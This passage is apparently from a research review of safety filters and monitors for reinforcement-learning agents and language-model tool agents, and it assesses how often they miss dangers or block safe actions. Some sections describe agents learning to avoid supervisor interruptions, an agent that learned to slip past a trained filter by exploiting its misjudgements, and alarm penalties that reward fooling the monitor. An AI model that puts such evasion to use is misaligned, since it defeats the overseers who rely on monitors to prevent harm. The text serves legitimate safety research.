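The opposite error, missing a danger, corrects itself, but only through accidents. Suppose a corridor has a true accident rate of 50 per cent, but both recorded passes were safe. The monitor lets the robot in, and in three cases out of four it blocks the corridor after one or two accidents. Over time, learning therefore corrects missed dangers but not false alarms. Even when the monitor rarely intervenes and accidents have stopped, it may still be blocking many safe actions.

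A neural network makes this less rigid, because experience in one corridor changes the estimates for similar ones. It can also spread a false alarm to neighbouring corridors. Conservative critics raise the scores of actions that are rare in the data, which makes it even harder for a blocked action to be judged safe. Occasional supervised passes through blocked corridors would supply the missing evidence, but they carry some risk and take up a supervisor's time.

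A more permissive threshold also provides that evidence, but the agent then learns about real dangers by causing harm. Accidents can also slow learning. In Recovery RL's tests, each violation ended the episode, so the agent gained no further experience from that run.

### When filtering costs no final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a perfect filter can eventually do its task as well as the best policy that never causes harm. Many researchers have assumed that a filter must limit the agent's eventual performance.

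They call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in the largest possible safe set. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The agent can therefore make the machine carry out any safe action by proposing it, and no proposal can produce an unsafe one. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a, then

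max over all a of { R(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

where R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount for later rewards. The left side defines the best value available with the filter, and the right side defines the best value available to any safe policy. Since the two sides are equal in every state, the best filtered policy earns as much as the best safe one.

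The result needs several conditions:

- The filter blocks every action that could take the machine out of the largest safe set, and no others.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards have a limit.
- The learning algorithm comes close to the best policy in the filtered environment, which usually requires enough exploration.
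- The same filter stays in place after training.

A learned critic breaks the first condition because it makes errors in both directions, and it breaks the third if it keeps learning. The first condition is also demanding because it allows no risk. If a gust of wind can have any strength, no action by a drone qualifies as safe. The theorem covers only the end of training, so a filter could still slow learning.

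Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. One used a learned value function to decide whether an action was safe. The other, a form of model predictive shielding with a learned backup policy, accepted an action if the simulated car could then stop within 100 steps. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

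The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The filter based on the value function allowed some, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. In the goal task, both filtered agents performed about as well as an unfiltered one. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than the one with the other filter. Two perfect filters should have led to the same final return, so filter quality affected final performance.

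Neither filter was perfect, so these results support the looser claim that a filter that permits enough actions can do little harm to performance. The simulating filter also benefited from a car that can safely stop and a simulator that predicts its motion exactly. The violation counts cover the 100,000 or 150,000 steps that trained the task policy, but not the 2 million simulated steps that trained the safety policy. The researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which would be expensive to do with a real car.

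### How much an imperfect filter can cost

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, derive a limit on the loss for imperfect monitors. Their method, SAILR, treats an alarm as the end of the run for learning purposes and gives the task policy a reward of −1. The backup policy still brings the machine to safety, but the task policy gets no credit for what follows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy's return falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

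2p/(1 − γ) + δ

where p is the probability that the best safe policy would trigger the monitor, with early steps counting more, and δ is how far the learning algorithm falls short of the best result in its altered environment. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger the monitor in 1 per cent of runs, the loss is at most 2 plus δ. At 10 per cent it could be 20, and at 50 per cent the limit is 100 and guarantees nothing.

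A false alarm therefore affects final performance only if it blocks something the best policy would do. Final performance doesn't change if all 15 blocked corridors lead to empty rooms, but it could drop to almost nothing if one of them is the only way to the loading bay. A false-alarm rate averaged over all states doesn't distinguish these cases.

SAILR also uses a different trigger. It compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of handing over to the backup policy at once, and raises an alarm if

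Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) > η

where Q is the predicted risk if the backup is in control from the next step onwards, and η is the threshold. If the proposed action has a risk of 0.9 and the backup's action also has a risk of 0.9, there is no alarm, because the backup wouldn't help. A trigger that uses only the first number would intervene anyway, and the agent would learn nothing about a state where intervention was useless.

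The threshold for this difference has to be very low, because small increases in risk can add up over a run. Wagener and colleagues prove that, if the risk estimate is never too low, a monitor with threshold η adds at most η/(1 − γ) to the estimated risk of using the backup policy from the start. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 could add up to 10 percentage points.

### Reliance on the monitor

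A policy that performs very well with its monitor can be dangerous once the monitor is removed. The theorem of Oh and colleagues allows this, because it applies only while the filter stays in place. The robot that cuts corners for a return of 7 behaves optimally under that filter.

Reliance on a monitor also makes harm more likely while the monitor is still on. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the task policy proposes a dangerous action in one run in 100, and the two errors are independent, harm occurs in about one run in 10,000. If the policy has learned to rely on the monitor and proposes a dangerous action in every run, harm occurs in one run in 100.

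SAILR is meant to produce a policy that is safe after the designer removes the monitor. Its penalty works if every state where the monitor might intervene also has an action the monitor would allow. Wagener and colleagues call a set of blocked actions with this property "partial". Since ordinary rewards are never negative, an agent that always has an allowed action can always do better than the penalty of −1. Without such an action, the agent may collect rewards on the way to an alarm it can't avoid and accept the penalty at the end. If the task policy can also choose the backup's actions, comparing an action's risk with the backup's risk guarantees the property, because the monitor always allows the action with the lowest predicted risk.

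One experiment used a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. A simple trigger based on the predicted height after the next action prevented every violation during training. Without it, the trained policy was consistently unsafe, probably because some states had no allowed action. Policies trained with a trigger based on predictions several steps ahead stayed safe when it was removed. A simulated test with the trigger switched off can therefore show whether an agent relies on it, which the number of violations during training can't.

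### Learning to avoid or ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid its supervisor. Suppose a robot can take a short route with a return of 10 or a long one with a return of 8. A supervisor stops it half the time on the short route, reducing the return to 4 when it does, and never stops it on the long route. The short route then has an average return of 7, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account chooses the long one.

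Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to prevent this. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns to do, so it doesn't learn to prevent or seek them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will choose the best available action at every later step, so it gives the short route its uninterrupted value of 10. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the machine takes next, including any interruption, and gives the same route a value of 7. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

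*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the result from interruptions to any change in an agent's actions. Its model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds to the usual description of an environment the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This probability can describe a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that when the agent makes a decision, it observes the state but not the modification.

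| Learning method | Effect of modifications on the final policy |
|---|---|
| Searching for the policy with the highest total reward, as evolution strategies do | Adapts to them, and may avoid or undermine them |
| Q-learning | Ignores them |
| Sarsa, updated with the next action executed | Adapts to them, and may favour states with fewer modifications |
| Sarsa, updated with an action drawn from the policy itself | Ignores them |

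These results assume a finite number of states and actions, agents that fully achieve their learning objective, and a training record that contains the executed actions. If the record is relabelled with the agent's proposed actions instead, a Q-learning agent learns the values of the filtered environment, so it can come to rely on the monitor or avoid it.

Training on executed actions can violate a condition of the standard proof that Q-learning converges, which requires the agent to carry out every action in every state many times. The agent can still do this if a supervisor interrupts only some of the time, but not if a filter always blocks an action. With such a filter, the delivery robot's estimate for cutting corners would stay at 8. If the reward counts deliveries but not damage, an agent that ignores interventions may keep proposing dangerous actions. Langlois and Everitt add that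 such an agent won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because it ignores how the damage affects its actions.

An agent can learn to avoid alarms by acting safely or by exploiting the monitor's errors. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to get past a trained filter with actions that the filter misjudged. A penalty for alarms can encourage this because it favors low risk scores even when the danger is high. If a critic gives a slippery ramp a risk score of zero, the penalty makes the ramp more attractive than a safe route with occasional false alarms. The number of alarms then falls during training while the real risk rises. A designer can detect this by counting actual violations in simulation, or by scoring the trained policy's runs with a second monitor that was not used in its training.

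## Do the same methods work for agents built on language models?

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to delete a file or send an email. The program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes its next call. The parts of a monitored robot have counterparts in this loop.

| Part | Robot or vehicle | Agent built on a language model |
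|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed, camera image | The conversation so far and the condition of the computer (files, permissions, running jobs) |
| Action | A motor command | A tool call or a passage of text |
| Task policy | A learned controller | The language model |
| Intervention | Braking, steering away, stopping | Blocking the call, pausing, asking a person |

The backup policy's task is usually easy, because a blocked call leaves the computer as it was and most software, unlike an aeroplane in flight, can wait. If a monitor checks every call before the program executes it, it can usually prevent harm as late as the harmful call itself. Waiting is less safe when a harmful process is already under way, such as a background job that is deleting files or an answer that appears on the user's screen as the model writes it.

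### A probability in place of a distance

An agent built on a language model can be one email away from leaking a file, and it has no equivalent of a vehicle's distance from a wall, which can be measured and shrinks at a limited rate. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. It describes the state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this description into one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". The probabilities of moving from each level to each other level in one step are estimated from recorded runs. If P is the matrix of these probabilities, P^h gives the probabilities over h steps, and the risk score is the entry in P^h for moving from the present level to "violated".

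An agent can go straight from a low risk level to a violation without passing through the levels in between. At the second-lowest level, "mild", an agent had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step. A control barrier function limits how fast a margin shrinks, so it would not help with such jumps. The risk at a given level also depends on the task. From "mild", the chance of a violation within five steps was 85 per cent in research and correspondence tasks but below 5 per cent in system administration and debugging.

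On test runs, the monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8 per cent of safe runs. But the monitor receives the task's category as an input, and the category alone predicts violations about as well. All 100 correspondence runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. Flagging every run in those two categories would catch 97 per cent of the violations, with false alarms in 12 per cent of safe runs. The detection figures therefore don't show that tracking an agent's steps improves detection.

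### Predicting what a tool call will lead to

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the SafetyDrift runs to predict the consequences of a proposed call. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how that summary would change if the program executed the call. It uses this prediction to compute a hazard score, which estimates whether the call is itself harmful, and a prefix-risk score, which estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The training target for prefix risk is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

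The system blocks the call if the hazard score reaches one threshold. Otherwise it combines the hazard score with recent averages of the prefix risk, and holds the call if the result reaches a second threshold. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on the highest scores of safe runs, with a stricter limit on false alarms for blocking than for holding. They used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, where most hazards arise in a single step.

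| Benchmark | Unsafe runs with an intervention | Average steps before the first harmful one | Safe runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.63 | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 0.61 | 9.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 0.27 | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 0.33 | 29.4% |

On the SafetyDrift benchmark, the system intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, which would mean there was one false alarm. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19 per cent. The observed false-alarm rate was roughly three to eight times as high on the other benchmarks as on SafetyDrift, much as it rose for robots when conditions changed.

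Three of the step averages are below 1, which is impossible under the paper's definition because it covers only runs with an early intervention. They make sense if runs without an early intervention count as zero. The SafetyDrift average is also longer than the three steps for which the training target is above zero, so many alarms came at steps that the network was trained to score as safe. The network may have learned to identify the type of task from the instructions, and on these runs the task type nearly determines the outcome. Testing it on tasks that end safely about half the time would show whether it does more than identify the task type.

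It isn't clear that intervening 3.63 steps ahead is an advantage for an agent. The extra time might prevent a crash in a vehicle, but blocking an agent at the harmful call prevents the same harm as stopping it earlier, and lets it do the useful work that comes before the call. Stopping early is worth the lost work if a person needs time to look into the case, or if the earlier steps can't be undone.

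Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard live on 100 cases, with an agent based on GPT-5.1. The agent stayed safe in 9 of 48 unsafe cases without the monitor and in 35 with it. It completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks without the monitor and 47 with it. That small loss is surprising, because the false-alarm target for this test was 60 per cent of safe runs. Either the thresholds produced far fewer alarms than intended, or the agent usually finished its task despite them.

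### One threshold for a stream of text

Early alarms matter more when a user reads the text as the model writes it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a very simple monitor for this case. After each step t, a second model, the verifier, estimates the probability s that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

s < λ

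and λ is the same at every step. A designer can set λ to limit either false alarms or missed detections, each counted per output, however many steps the output has. The limit can hold on average or with a chosen confidence.

In one experiment, "unsafe" meant a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 per cent of the problems and a small Mistral model solved 26 per cent. The other experiments used conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model, and FineHarm, a set of single replies. The false-alarm rate stayed within its target throughout. The comparison method, e-valuator, learns a separate estimator for every step. On the mathematics problems, it caught more errors than the single threshold but caught them later. The single threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a solution on average. These averages cover only the errors that each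 monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches hard cases near the end will look slower.

The choice of verifier affected detection more than the choice of rule. With a verifier trained to judge unfinished text, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful replies in FineHarm. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it caught fewer than 80 per cent of the harmful conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation. At a false-alarm target of about 30 per cent, the monitor then caught around 50 per cent of the Mistral model's wrong answers, down from over 90 per cent.

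Limiting missed detections also worked, but a low limit led to many false alarms, especially for Claude. The paper links this to Claude's larger share of correct answers. But the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are wrongly flagged, so having more correct answers can't raise it. A likelier reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like its correct work.

### When the threshold makes almost no difference

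In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) found that moving the thresholds had no effect on safety. Their monitor examines an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions or irreversible actions, and an inspector searches each call's details for passwords and sensitive files. A learned risk score then helps determine whether the monitor allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision.

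On 128 test plans, the monitor caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and interrupted 1 of 25 safe ones at every threshold setting. The paper explains that the rules fire on every unsafe plan, though six got through. Any broken rule leads to some intervention, so the score decides whether to interrupt only when a plan breaks no rule. Thirty of the plans broke no rule, and the six unsafe ones among them must have had very low scores. When a plan broke exactly one critical rule, the score determined whether the monitor blocked it or asked for confirmation. This helped to raise the share of plans that got the right response from 37 to 64 per cent.

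The result may reflect the test set more than the method. The researchers generated nearly all the plans from templates and wrote the rules themselves, adding three of the nine during development. They acknowledge that the thresholds would matter if more plans were of middling risk. They also wrote 200 plans that avoid the vocabulary of the rules. The monitor interrupted 16 of the 35 safe plans in this set, or 46 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the earlier test. The paper gives conflicting figures for the unsafe plans the monitor missed, equivalent to about 6, 14 and 21 per cent. The threshold sweep covered only the template plans, so it can't show whether better thresholds would help on the harder ones.

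A third test paired harmful requests with harmless ones that need the same tools. The reported precision and recall imply that NEXUS flagged about 70 per cent of the harmful plans and 68 per cent of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing.

### Harm that depends on permission

A collision counts as a collision no matter who ordered the movement, but whether deleting a folder is harmful or helpful depends on what its owner wanted. In one SafetyDrift run that Lin and colleagues reproduce, an agent was repairing a program that relied on a vulnerable software package. It read a security report, searched the code and then requested a page from the public index of Python packages. DreamGuard's score fell to 0.007 just before the request and rose to 0.921 when the agent made it, so the system held the call. The alarm is correct according to the labels, but many developers would call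 the request routine. The labelling rules are based on the tool and the files involved, not on what a message contains, so an email can count as a leak even if the private details have been removed.

People also disagree about when harm begins. For the three benchmarks that came without step labels, two reviewers chose the same first harmful step in 80 to 88 per cent of cases. A disagreement of one step matters a good deal where the average warning comes less than one step ahead.

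*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this problem directly, by presenting monitors with scenarios in which one operation appears under four different authorisations.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the permission checkers of three coding agents wrongly blocked 10 to 42 per cent of authorised actions and missed 67 to 92 per cent of unauthorised ones when the request didn't state what the user had authorised. Adding that information reduced wrong blocks to 2 or 3 per cent and misses to between 8 and 26 per cent. For two of the three agents, switching to a stronger model without adding it didn't reduce misses.

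### What a pause costs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. A fast filter, set to block uncertain cases, checks each action that could do serious damage. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons through the same evidence and decides whether to block it. As with FIPER, requiring two flags before blocking reduces false alarms but increases misses.

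| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true rate behind the 17 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

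With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. That would be intolerable if each alarm ended the session, but in this system the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way after one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person. False alarms do more harm when they end the run. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) stops a coding agent that seems likely to fail. This reduced the text the model had to process by 34 per cent, but the monitor's false-positive rate was 13.6 per cent, and a false alarm can discard work that would have succeeded.

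Asking a person also causes little disruption, but it may not prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automatic monitor blocked 89 per cent. Under the expected-cost rule, if asking and blocking cost the same, the risk has to be about 6.5 times as high to justify asking as to justify blocking. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so a person who sees few alarms might do better.

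### Comparing false-alarm rates

False-alarm rates can't be compared directly if they are counted in different units, such as actions, runs or plans. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a larger unit, a set of ten attempts at the same task, because each attempt gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10 per cent of these sets produced them in 18.7 to 20 per cent. DreamGuard's 29.4 per cent on the same benchmark is a rate per run, so these figures don't show which monitor is better.

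Gao also found that a monitor can rank runs well and still fail at a strict threshold. One monitor, which used the language model's internal numbers, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single runs. With its threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 sets that contained an unsafe attempt. Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29 safe cases, and another test had only 23.

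The SafetyDrift monitor and DreamGuard can be compared more directly, since both false-alarm rates are counted per run, on runs from the same collection. The SafetyDrift monitor raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent) and DreamGuard on 1 of 27 (3.7 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

False alarm rates measured in the same unit still aren't comparable if the cases differ. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent and the 42 per cent in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* both count harmless actions that Claude Code's monitor blocked. But Anthropic measured mostly routine work by its own employees, while the other study used test cases about the limits of a user's permission.
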